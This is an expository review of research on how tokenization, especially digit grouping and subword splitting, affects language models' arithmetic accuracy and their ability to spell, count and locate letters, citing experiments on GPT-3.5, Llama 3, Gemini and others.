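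An experiment on GPT-3.5 suggests that how the input digits are grouped matters in larger models too. Singh and Strouse gave the model problems with digits grouped left to right and used worked examples to make it answer in right-to-left groups. This helped less than having the model first rewrite the whole problem in right-to-left groups and then answer, so GPT-3.5 benefited from reading the regrouped problem as well as from writing a regrouped answer. The Llama 3 test fits this, because right-to-left grouping helped only at lengths where it also changed how the addends were split.

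Both tests changed the direction of grouping rather than the number of digits per token, so they don't directly contradict the small-model experiment, but they are a good reason not to attribute every difference between tokenizers to the output.

### How larger models read numbers

A model that receives 347 as a single token can learn which digits it contains. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, compared Llama 3 8B, which has three-digit tokens, with Mistral 7B, which has single-digit tokens. They looked for a circular pattern in the models' internal states, in which each digit *t* from 0 to 9 corresponds to a point on a circle:

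$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

Probes that used a separate circle for each decimal place recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral. Probes for the number's whole value almost always failed.

Levy and Geva also changed these patterns inside Llama 3 to test whether the model used them. When they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, the model's output changed exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Llama 3 therefore seems to use the circular patterns, but it probably represents the number in other ways too.

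The similar results for two different tokenizers suggest that large models can largely overcome the grouping of digits within a short number in their input. The grouping constrains their output more, because the tokenizer fixes how many digits each output token contains.

### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, probed three models just before they began writing a three-digit sum. The probes could recover all three digits from Llama 3 8B, which writes the answer as one token. Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B write one digit at a time, and the probes could recover their first digit, the second less reliably, and the third less than 24% of the time.

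From these results, the researchers suggest that models look only one digit ahead when they estimate a carry. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so a carry into the hundreds is certain. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. A model that looks only at the tens has to guess whether the answer begins with 3 or 4. Gemma and Mistral made most of their errors on the first digit in this kind of problem.

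Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the shortcut should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1% without a worked example. But they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Nine is the most common sum and comes from 10 of the 100 possible pairs, so the figure for random digits should be about 95%. Gemma did somewhat better, which suggests it sometimes uses information from further ahead.

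Llama 3 showed the same weakness on longer numbers. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, the model has to write 223 first, but the last digit of that token depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in such problems. In the abstract of their paper's published version, Baeumel and colleagues report finding this limit in all the models they investigated, regardless of tokenization and size.

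Three-digit tokens have an advantage in handling carries, because a carry crosses a token boundary only at every third digit. Singh and Strouse set aside the problems in which left-to-right grouping misaligned the answer, and found that nearly all of GPT-3.5's remaining errors were off by one, almost always in the last digit of a token. That digit is the one most directly affected by a carry from the next token, which the model has not yet written.

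### Separate pathways for each digit

Llama 3 seems to compute the digits of a three-digit token partly in parallel. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) examined Llama 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all have three-digit tokens. They searched for neurons whose activity depended mainly on the digits in one decimal place, and found largely distinct groups for units, tens and hundreds. In Llama 3 8B, these groups together included about 60% of the neurons in the layers they examined.

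To test whether the groups affected the answer, the team copied their activity from one problem into another. While the model was solving 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the units group with its activity during 261 + 512 = 773. If the pathways are separate, only the last digit should change, giving 573. The table shows how often swapping one group produced the intended answer in addition problems:

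| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The swaps often failed, particularly in the largest model, but when they changed the answer, they mostly changed only the intended digit. These problems were all sums without carries. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers copied in activity for the units digit from a problem that did produce a carry. The units digit of the answer usually changed while the tens digit stayed the same, so the model probably handles carries elsewhere.

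Gemma 2 9B, which writes single digits, showed a different pattern. Just before it wrote the first digit of an answer, it had a large group for the hundreds, a group for the tens that shrank after a few layers, and no group for the units. This pattern matches the computation for that digit, which requires the hundreds digit and an estimate of the carry from the tens. It also fits the argument that output grouping determines what a model computes in each pass, but Gemma differs from the other models in training and design as well as tokenizer.

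### Periodic number representations

The tokenizer can also affect whether a network learns the repeating patterns in numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the embedding vectors of the tokens from 0 to 999. A part of the vector that repeats every 10 numbers has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so it can encode the last digit. A part that repeats every two numbers can separate odd from even.

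Every language model examined had repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but such patterns are not always useful. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a probe could not recover the last digit from it. Even a count of how often each number appears in text shows these periods, presumably because people favour round numbers.

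To isolate the tokenizer's role, Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers on addition alone. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, the models developed clear patterns from which probes could recover the last digit almost perfectly. When numbers had up to three digits and each was a single token, the patterns varied with the random seed and training algorithm, and the probes performed near chance. The team then compared two tokenizers on the same six-digit addition task. The usable patterns appeared with three-digit tokens but not when most six-digit numbers were single tokens.

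Their explanation is that longer sums force a model to work in cycles. When groups line up from the right, each token of the answer, *c*, follows from the matching tokens *a* and *b* and a carry *γ* of 0 or 1:

$$c = (a + b + \gamma) \bmod 1000$$

In the earlier example, 789 + 791 is 1580, so the last token is 580. A circular representation is useful here because the last token starts again from 000 after 999. If the whole sum fits into one token, it never wraps around like this, so the task doesn't favor a circular representation.

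Training on the three-digit task with single tokens was also unreliable. With one common training algorithm, a model learned to solve new problems from one seed but not from the other. Baeumel and colleagues saw similar unreliability in networks about a hundredth the size, which makes it less likely that their result was due only to using tiny models.

Models trained on ordinary text do not need addition problems to develop these patterns, because they can also learn them from the words and other numbers around a number. Fu and colleagues found that probes could recover the last digit almost perfectly in eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. GPT-2 has irregular number tokens, while DeepSeek-V3, unlike DeepSeek-V2, has a token for every number up to 999. The tokenizer therefore matters much less for these patterns in large language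 models than in networks trained only on addition.

How much the patterns improve arithmetic is less certain. Fu and colleagues trained two of their language models further on six-digit and nine-digit addition, and the one with usable patterns learned much faster. But the other had been trained on text in which the researchers had replaced every number with a random one, so it also lacked much other knowledge about numbers.

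## How much does digit grouping change arithmetic scores?

Digit grouping can change an addition score by a couple of points or by more than 80, depending on which problems a test contains. The largest measured effects come from OpenAI models of 2023. Researchers have since trained models from scratch with different digit rules, and the models with one digit per token usually score slightly higher in addition and much higher in multiplication.

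### Regrouping digits with commas

Singh and Strouse published the first systematic comparison of left-to-right and right-to-left digit grouping in February 2024. They could not replace the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface takes text rather than tokens, so they used commas to control the grouping. The tokenizer normally splits 8302080 from the left into 830, 208 and 0, but writing it as 8,302,080 produces the right-to-left groups 8, 302 and 080.

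The test had 90 addition problems with addends of seven to nine digits, ten for each combination of lengths. Every addend therefore took three number tokens, whether its digits were grouped from the left or the right. The table shows the results for the March 2023 versions of both models, which were given eight worked examples before each problem.

| Model | Left to right (no commas) | Right to left (commas) |
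|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

GPT-3.5 answered 68 of 90 problems correctly without commas and 88 with them. A score of 75.6% on 90 problems has a margin of error of about nine points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a difference of 20 problems is very unlikely to be due to chance. More worked examples reduced the gap slightly. With only one example, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5% without commas and 95.6% with them.

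Accuracy hardly changed when Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with other separators, such as spaces or hash signs (8#302#080). This suggests that the benefit of commas doesn't depend on people usually writing large numbers that way.

Commas also add tokens and therefore forward passes, which might have raised accuracy on their own. To check this, the researchers put separators at the left-to-right boundaries, which gave the prompt exactly as many tokens as the comma version. They also tried extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, which lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to as many as 240, close to the comma version's 247. Neither change closed the gap. The left-to-right separators often lowered accuracy further, and GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of a number, as if the last group in 830,208,0 were incomplete.

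### The fourth digit

Singh and Strouse then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 problems with controlled answer lengths. With left-to-right grouping, the model solved 844 of the 900 problems whose answer was as long as the longer addend. It solved only 33 (8.25%) of the other 400, in which a final carry made the answer longer than both addends and shifted its token boundaries. With right-to-left grouping, it missed only 25 of the 1,300, so it must have solved at least 375 of those 400.

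Apart from two replies that were invalid or had the wrong length, every wrong answer GPT-3.5 gave to the 400 problems had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong. The fourth digit is the first digit of the answer's second token. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the answer's tokens are 118, 315 and 36. The wrong digit was only slightly more likely to be off by one than by some other amount, so a missed carry cannot account for most of these errors. Singh and Strouse take the pattern as evidence that the model followed a systematic but flawed procedure, because vague recall of similar sums would have scattered the errors.

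Problems whose answer is longer than both addends can account for almost the whole gap in the first test. If the numbers were random, about 21 of the original 90 problems were of this kind. At the error rates from the larger set, GPT-3.5 should have missed about 23 of the 90, and it missed 22. Correctly run tests could give very different scores depending on how many of these problems they include. GPT-3.5 would have scored 8% on a test with only such problems and 94% on a test with none.

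When GPT-3.5 rewrote the problem with commas before solving it, it scored nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. The model could do the arithmetic, but it regrouped the digits only when it wrote them out.

Singh and Strouse also tested the reverse instruction, giving GPT-3.5 problems with commas and worked examples that answered in left-to-right groups. After one example, the model used that format in only 13.3% of its replies and otherwise kept answering in right-to-left groups. After eight examples, it used the format 98.9% of the time, but its accuracy dropped.

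Later versions of GPT-4 were less sensitive to the direction of grouping, by varying amounts. These tests measure which format suits a model that OpenAI had already trained on left-to-right groups. They don't show which tokenizer produces the better model after training, which is what a developer choosing one needs to know.

### One model trained with several tokenizers

Singh and Strouse wrote that the ideal experiment would train the same architecture on the same data and vary only the number tokenization. Hugging Face came fairly close, training models of about 1.45 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. It used GPT-2's tokenizer for plain BPE, DeepSeek's for single digits, Llama 3's for three-digit groups, and a modified version of Llama 3's that groups digits from right to left.

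The models then solved addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems after five worked examples. The table gives average accuracy by number of digits:

| Digits | Plain BPE | Three-digit, left to right | Three-digit, right to left | Single-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
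| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Splitting numbers into single digits or groups of three made little difference on one-digit and two-digit problems. On three-digit problems, the single-digit model solved more than twice as many as the model that grouped digits from right to left, and almost four times as many as the one that grouped them from left to right. All the models did poorly on longer problems, so these results reflect an early stage of learning arithmetic.

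Right-to-left grouping did better than left-to-right grouping in every row, and Hugging Face reports the same for each operation except multiplication. Its results may understate the benefit for decimals, because its code also groups the digits after a decimal point from the right. The code splits the 1415 in 0.1415 into 1 and 415 but keeps the 141 in 0.141 whole, so the tenths and hundredths of the two numbers do not line up.

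Scores also vary with the random seed. To estimate this noise, Hugging Face trained three more models with the tokenizer whose scores varied most, and used the standard deviation of the four runs on each task as an upper bound for all tokenizers. Four runs give only a rough estimate, and the true spread could be more than three times as large. The table has no margins of error. A difference of 0.01 between plain BPE and left-to-right grouping could easily be noise, but the lead for single-digit tokenization is large and appears in all three of the longer problem sizes.

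Hugging Face also matched the total number of parameters, giving models with larger vocabularies fewer layers to offset their larger embedding tables. The left-to-right and right-to-left models had the same vocabulary and depth, which makes that comparison the cleanest. Plain BPE did worst despite having the most layers, so depth cannot explain its result. The single-digit model had a smaller vocabulary than the three-digit models, and an extra layer or two may explain a little of its lead.

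The single-digit model scored highest even though it probably saw fewer numbers in its 120 billion tokens, since long numbers take more tokens when every digit is separate. However, it had more forward passes to write each answer, and the matching did not equalize these. The three original tokenizers also split words and code differently, so the experiment compares whole tokenizers rather than digit rules alone.

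The differences were smaller on two sets of simple word problems, MAWPS and SVAMP. Single-digit and three-digit tokenizers generally did better than plain BPE, but the gap between those two was less clear. Word problems also test whether the model understands the text and picks the right operation, and neither depends much on how the tokenizer groups digits.

### Aligned groups still lose to single digits

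Single digits also beat aligned groups, so misalignment cannot be the only reason they did better. *Number Cookbook* (2024) describes models of 0.1, 0.9 and 3 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on a single task with numbers of one to eight digits. The tasks were whole-number addition, decimal addition and multiplication, and the tokenizers used aligned groups of one, two or three digits. In the 0.9-billion-parameter models, single digits gave the best accuracy on all three tasks, and three-digit groups did poorly. The single-digit lead was larger on numbers longer than those in training. Larger models made better use of two-digit and three-digit tokens, but these tokens at best matched single digits.

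This comparison measured accuracy against the number of problems each model had seen, which avoids the unequal data in the Hugging Face experiment. The single-digit models still used more tokens and more computation per problem.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, treated digit grouping as a choice of number base. A model with single-digit tokens works in base 10, and one with aligned three-digit tokens works in base 1000. The team trained Pythia models, which are open research models, at five sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model learned to add or multiply numbers of up to ten digits from a training set of 8,192 to 524,288 examples.

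When models were trained from scratch, those using base 10 needed less data than those using base 100 or base 1000 to reach the same accuracy, at every model size. As the training data grew, the gap on addition problems closed because all the models approached a perfect score, but the gap on multiplication problems widened. Exact answers to multiplication problems were so rare that the team had to score how close each answer came.

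Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage to how often each token appears in training. A ten-digit answer contains ten single-digit tokens, each with ten possible values, so a given digit appears about once per answer. In base 1000, the same answer contains four tokens with up to 1,000 possible values each, so a given token appears about once in 250 answers. Covering every token therefore takes far more training examples in base 1000.

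If that explanation is right, the advantage should shrink in models that have already seen a great deal of text, and it did. When the team started from the pretrained Pythia models, the three bases gave similar addition scores, although base 10 stayed ahead in multiplication. Pythia's original tokenizer often joins digits, which should have favoured the larger bases. The study is weaker because the team did not search for the best training settings for each base, and some training runs collapsed.

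### One token for a whole number

Some researchers instead put a whole number into one token. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) compares three such encodings with single-digit and three-digit tokens. An ordinary vocabulary would need an entry for every possible number, so these methods use one shared number token and calculate a vector for each value.

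The first encoding, xVal, multiplies a fixed vector by the number's value. It cannot represent many digits precisely, because the network has to fit all values into a narrow range. FoNE places the number on a series of circles, one for each decimal place, much like the circular patterns that Levy and Geva found inside Llama 3. In simplified form, the circle for place *k* holds the point

$$F_k(x) = e^{2\pi i x / 10^k}, \qquad F_k(x + y) = F_k(x) \cdot F_k(y)$$

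To add two numbers, a model only has to multiply the matching points, which rotates each circle by the right amount and handles carries automatically. Multiplication has no such shortcut, so the model has to recover the digits of both numbers from the circles, multiply those digits, handle the carries and convert the result back.

Kreitner and colleagues based the third encoding, BitTokens, on the binary format that computers use for decimal numbers. The format's 64 bits hold a sign, an exponent and the significant digits, and each bit becomes one entry of the vector. The encoding also includes the bits of the number's reciprocal, so a model can turn division into multiplication. To write a number, the model predicts all the bits in one forward pass.

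The team trained models of 117 million parameters on ordinary text and six number tasks at once, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The table shows how often each model got the exact answer:

| Task | Three-digit tokens | Single-digit tokens | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 0.926 | 0.962 | 0.002 | 0.767 | 0.977 |
| Multiplication | 0.290 | 0.784 | 0.030 | 0.164 | 0.978 |
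| Division | 0.379 | 0.514 | 0.013 | 0.136 | 0.982 |

Addition scores were 4 points higher with single-digit tokens than with three-digit tokens, and multiplication scores were 49 points higher. BitTokens did better than both, using about 8 tokens for a multiplication problem and its answer, compared with about 32 for three-digit tokens and about 50 for single digits.

These results depended heavily on a training schedule that moved from easy problems to harder ones. In multiplication, BitTokens got 99% of the significant digits correct before its first error with the full schedule, but only 39% without it. Single digits fell less, from 89% to 48%, so a developer who tried BitTokens with ordinary training might conclude that it was the worse encoding.

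*Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that none of three alternatives to standard BPE gave a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability. The alternatives were special number encodings, byte-level models, and a method that moves a trained model to a tokenizer with controlled digit groups by teaching it to imitate the original model.

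That test is harder to pass than an arithmetic test, because a method fails if it improves arithmetic but worsens language. It also includes converted models, which have to relearn part of what they knew. The small models that Kreitner and colleagues trained from scratch had nothing to relearn, and those with BitTokens also predicted ordinary text well. The two results are compatible, but the ICML result is probably the better guide for changing an existing model's tokenizer.

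### The Gemini exception

Commas helped GPT-3.5 because they changed its digit groups. They should help much less with a model that already reads every digit separately. Reddy and colleagues provide a partial check of this. They gave four large models 336 arithmetic expressions, written with plain numbers and in six regional formats, such as 922,436.38 and the European 922.436,38.

Some of the models did at least as well with commas every three digits as with plain numbers. The other formats usually lowered accuracy, though most models still did fairly well, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with every kind of formatted number. It was the only one of the four models with single-digit tokens. Reddy and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the result but note that it cannot fully explain it.

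The evidence for that suggestion is weak. Single-digit tokens explain why commas would not help Gemini, but not why they would hurt. Qwen3 4B also splits numbers into single digits, yet it had the best peak score of the small models in the same study, close to that of the large ones. Worked examples removed nearly all of Gemini's formatting errors, which suggests it had trouble following the requested format. Reddy and colleagues also cite Kreitner and colleagues for the claim that splitting numbers finely can harm numerical reasoning, but in the Kreitner team's own experiment, single digits beat three-digit groups at every arithmetic operation in the table above.

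The format study's one statistical result about tokens comes from a regression across models and formats, in which each additional token per digit went with about 40% lower odds of a correct answer. The regression has a separate baseline for each model, so this figure mostly reflects how unusual separators add tokens to a number within one model. It is weak evidence on whether a developer should choose single digits or groups of three.

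### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement over single-digit tokens comes from differences in how much training the models had. When Kreitner and colleagues trained models on one task at a time, with the full budget of 10 billion tokens for each, the three-digit model got 99.9% of the significant digits right before its first error and the single-digit model got 100%. The same pattern appears at a much larger scale in GPT-4, which reached 98.9% with three-digit tokens once commas had aligned them. Three-digit tokens harm addition most in small models with limited practice.

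More practice did not close the gap in multiplication. Even with the whole budget, the three-digit model got 56% of the significant digits right, compared with 96% for the single-digit model. One possible reason is that a multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries, while one for three-digit tokens has a million. Larger groups reduce the number of products to combine, from 225 to 25 for two 15-digit numbers, but each product is much harder to learn. Addition is easier in either case because it only combines groups in the same place. The size of the tokenizer effect on a benchmark that mixes operations can therefore depend on how much multiplication it contains.

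The length of the numbers also matters, because models often fail on numbers with more tokens than those in their training data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models on numbers of up to ten digits and then tested them on longer ones. A base-10 model dropped the eleventh digit. For 83186863480 + 3 it returned 8318686351, the correct answer to 8318686348 + 3. The base-1000 model was right 90% of the time when it added an 11-digit number to one of up to eight digits, because an 11-digit number still fits into four tokens, the same as the longest numbers in training. Its accuracy quickly fell to zero once a number needed a fifth token.

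*Number Cookbook* reports the opposite for longer numbers, with single-digit tokens scoring much higher. Its models had no earlier training on text, whereas the Pythia models that handled 11 digits did. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained from scratch often failed to line up tokens at unfamiliar lengths, so fewer tokens may help only a model that has already learned to track positions.

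The number of output steps also affects which tokenizer scores best. When Kreitner and colleagues trained models to calculate the mean of a short list, models using three-digit tokens got 98% of the significant digits right, those using single digits got 97%, and those using BitTokens got 53%. A model using BitTokens has to finish the calculation in one forward pass, so it cannot build on digits it has already written. The finding that extra spaces did not help GPT-3.5 is consistent with this, because a space holds no partial result for the model to use later.

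Because so many things influence scores, the digit rule poorly predicts how commercial models compare. Kreitner and colleagues also tested large models from 2025 on 500 problems per task. The table shows exact answers with reasoning switched off or, for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, set to a minimum. Kreitner and colleagues count Qwen3 among the models with larger number tokens, but its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, as Reddy and colleagues show for a smaller model of the same family.

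| Model | Digits per token | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 | Several | 76.6% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Several | 74.6% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One | 72.2% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K2 | Several | 70.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | One | 64.4% | 18.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Several | 50.0% | 15.6% |

Single-digit models appear near the top and bottom of both columns. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on addition problems may be partly due to its longer outputs, since even at its minimum setting it wrote about 100 tokens per problem, compared with about 20 for GPT-5.

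Reasoning changed scores more than any digit-grouping rule did in the from-scratch experiments. GPT-5's score on multiplication problems rose from 14.2% to 97.8% with its reasoning set to high, where it wrote an average of 8,749 tokens per problem. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out that the closed models did.

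## Why do subword models misspell and miscount the letters in words they understand?

A subword model can describe a strawberry correctly and still miscount the r's in the word because it receives only token numbers, not letters. It has to infer each token's spelling from its training text, where almost every sentence containing a word gives some clue to its meaning but very few give any clue to its letters.

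Researchers disagree about how much subword tokenization explains the counting failures, because a model that can identify every letter in a word must still count them.

### How a model learns to spell

A model has to learn the spelling of the same word many times, because capitalization and the preceding character can change the word's tokens. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) varied both to write "strawberry" in 16 ways, and GPT-4's tokenizer used 22 different tokens for them. For example, "Strawberry" starts with the token "Str" and "(strawberry" with the token "(str", and the model has to learn the letters of each token separately.

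A model can learn spelling indirectly from ordinary text in several ways. A typo such as "strawbery" puts unusual tokens into a familiar context. Plurals and other variants put related tokens into similar sentences. Some texts spell words out letter by letter. Capitals or punctuation can also split a word that is normally one token into several shorter ones.

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, measured some sources of spelling knowledge by removing them. They trained small GPT-style models on altered versions of the same web text. A probe then predicted from a token's embedding vector whether the token contained a given letter. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

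| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each token replaced by its own random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The probe reached 58.2% with BPE tokens even on text made of random letters, which contains no clues from language. The information it used must have come from the merge rules, because the probe did no better than chance when each token was a whole word.

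Merge rules reveal information about letters by restricting where token boundaries fall. If a tokenizer merges t and h early, it will rarely end one token with t and start the next with h. A model that learns which tokens follow each other therefore learns something about their first and last letters. Sato and Sasano tested this with merge rules they set themselves. The probe scored 62.4% on random letters, and 50.1% after they shuffled the tokens to destroy the pattern.

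English spelling also restricts which letters can follow each other. To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano cut every word into three-letter pieces, regardless of merge rules. The probe scored 50.1% on pieces that began a word and 80.3% on later pieces. It scored 75.3% on BPE tokens of similar length that began a word. Sato and Sasano attribute the 30-point gap between first and later pieces to spelling patterns, and the 25-point gap between tokenizers to merge rules. This division may be too simple, because the first piece of a word also limits which letters can come next, and it is surprising that the probe found nothing there.

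Meaning and grammar also give clues to spelling. Many words that begin with "sl" have to do with sliding, and many that end in "ly" are adverbs. When Sato and Sasano removed such clues from models that read whole words, accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points for each kind, a substantial share of the models' original 11-point margin over chance.

The experiment did not isolate the effects of typos, word lists or spelled-out words, so nobody knows how much they contribute, and larger models may rely on them more. But the results suggest that a new tokenizer changes both the token boundaries and the evidence from which a model learns to spell. The probe was also less accurate on longer tokens: it was right 80.4% of the time for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

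### Spelling a word and using its letters

Models of moderate size can spell most of their tokens. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four models of about 7 billion parameters single tokens of at least five letters and asked for the letters in order. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens perfectly. Amber 6.7B, which has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, spelled 58.9% perfectly.

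The embeddings hold only part of a token's spelling. In three of the four models, a probe recovered a token's first letter from its embedding more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later position. Probes recovered the later letters almost perfectly only from the upper layers, while the model was spelling the word.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite in *Character Information in Language Models*. They tested 16 models and found that the embeddings already contained about 70% of the letter information their probes could find at a word's own tokens. But the probes found far less than a full spelling. They also tested for the first, last and most frequent letters, and common endings such as "-ed" probably make the last letter easier to learn than the fourth.

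Spelling a word out is a fairly easy test, because the model writes one letter per forward pass and can refer back to the earlier ones. In *CUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) tested whether models can also manipulate letters. Their benchmark pairs most letter tasks with the same task on whole words. For example, a model has to insert a new letter after every occurrence of a given letter in a word, and in the matching task, a new word after every occurrence of a given word in a sentence. Other pairs cover deleting, substituting and swapping. A model that succeeds with words but fails with letters has evidently understood the instruction.

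Edman and colleagues gave models of 7 to 132 billion parameters four worked examples per task. The models spelled words well and could join separate letters back into words. They were much worse at changing letters than at changing words. On insertion, Command-R+ scored 72.8 points lower with letters than with words. Most models did no better than chance at choosing which of two words was spelled more like a third, although all but one could usually tell which was closer in meaning.

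The word tasks are also easier because a common word usually has its own token, while a letter inside a word does not. To insert a letter, the model has to work out the spelling, change it, and write the result in tokens that may share nothing with the originals. CUTE therefore shows that the problem lies in working with letters, but it cannot separate the effect of the tokenizer from the difficulty of the steps that follow. Edman and colleagues expected character-level models to do well, but knew of none trained to follow instructions.

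### Counting letters and locating them

The "strawberry" question is now a poor test. By November 2025, leading models answered the original version correctly, but Rabe and colleagues could still get wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini with small variations, such as a misspelled word. They suspected that developers had trained models on the original question.

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) avoided this problem by drawing 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large text collection. Their benchmark separates counting from indexing, which means finding a letter's position, starting from 0. They tested seven models with public tokenizers and told them to reply with only a number.

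| Task | Example | Average score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first occurrence | e in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last occurrence | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

Counting one letter, as in the strawberry question, was the easiest of the four tasks. Uzan and Pinter then examined how properties of each word and its tokens correlated with correct answers. A correlation of −1 or 1 is a perfect link, 0 is no link, and a negative value means that accuracy falls as the property increases. Each cell gives the average for all seven models, followed by the figure for GPT-4o.

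| Task | Word length | Correct answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | −0.21 / −0.10 | −0.31 / −0.34 | −0.05 / 0.01 | n/a |
| Count the different letters | −0.38 / −0.30 | −0.23 / −0.10 | −0.14 / −0.11 | n/a |
| Find the first occurrence | −0.19 / −0.14 | −0.31 / −0.17 | 0.00 / 0.06 | −0.23 / −0.25 |
| Find the last occurrence | −0.19 / −0.18 | 0.07 / −0.13 | −0.04 / 0.02 | −0.15 / −0.26 |

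When models counted one letter in a word, the number of tokens in the word made almost no difference to their accuracy, but they made more errors when the letter occurred more often. In the indexing tasks, they made more errors when the letter was in a long token, where the model has to work out the letter's position inside the token.

On each indexing task, token length is the strongest predictor for only GPT-4o and one other model, although Uzan and Pinter call it the strongest predictor for indexing generally. When the models had to find a letter's first occurrence, the letter's position predicted errors better than token length, averaged over all seven models. Even for GPT-4o, token length explains only 6% to 7% of the variation in correct answers.

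Splitting may affect scores even though the number of tokens has near-zero correlations with them. Models do worse on longer words, which tend to have more tokens, so words with more tokens should have scored lower if splitting had no effect of its own. Among words of the same length, extra splits may help a little, which would fit the finding that long tokens hurt.

### Do tokens hide the letters?

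According to Uzan and Pinter, some earlier studies, including one by Zhang, Cao and You, treated tokenization as crucial to these failures, while others considered it insignificant.

Tokens do not make exact counting impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of its occurrences in the word's tokens. For the r's in "strawberry", the sum is

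$$\#_r(\text{str}) + \#_r(\text{aw}) + \#_r(\text{berry}) = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3$$

A model could count the letters in a word by memorising how many of each letter every token contains and adding up the numbers. For GPT-4's vocabulary and 26 letters, this would take a table of about 2.6 million entries. Since counting is possible this way, the argument against tokens has to be that they make it harder to learn.

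Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, reject that claim too. They asked nine models to count letters in 500 words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and the others scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. They then made the tokenizer split each word into single letters, which left accuracy about the same or lowered it. None of the indirect methods they tried, such as putting dashes or spaces between the letters, helped every model.

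Like the comma tests on GPT-3.5, this experiment measures how well a trained model handles an unfamiliar format, not how well it would count if it had been trained on single letters from the start. A method that doesn't help every model can also still help some. The experiment does show that making the letters visible is not enough, because the model also has to be able to count them.

Xu and Ma also found that GPT-4o reached nearly 100% with the same tokenizer when it reasoned step by step. They take this as evidence that the models already have the necessary knowledge and skills. But a model that reasons in writing can spell the word out first, which turns each letter into a token. The result is therefore consistent both with tokens hiding letters and with the model needing more steps to count. Later reasoning models also benefit from working in writing.

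The evidence from fine-tuning is similarly ambiguous. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3's letter-counting score from 34.6% to 70.4%, so the model could improve a lot with its old tokenizer. But the training examples included written reasoning, and the skill hardly transferred to other counting tasks.

Models also miscount things that tokens do not hide, such as the items in a list. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that models counted list items 7 to 24 points more accurately when the items were random strings, even though each string took about four times as many tokens. Random strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more tokens always make counting harder.

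### Does the model know the answer and suppress it?

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that models often compute the right count and then override it. They tested 12 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions whose correct answers were evenly split among 1, 2 and 3. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models usually answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

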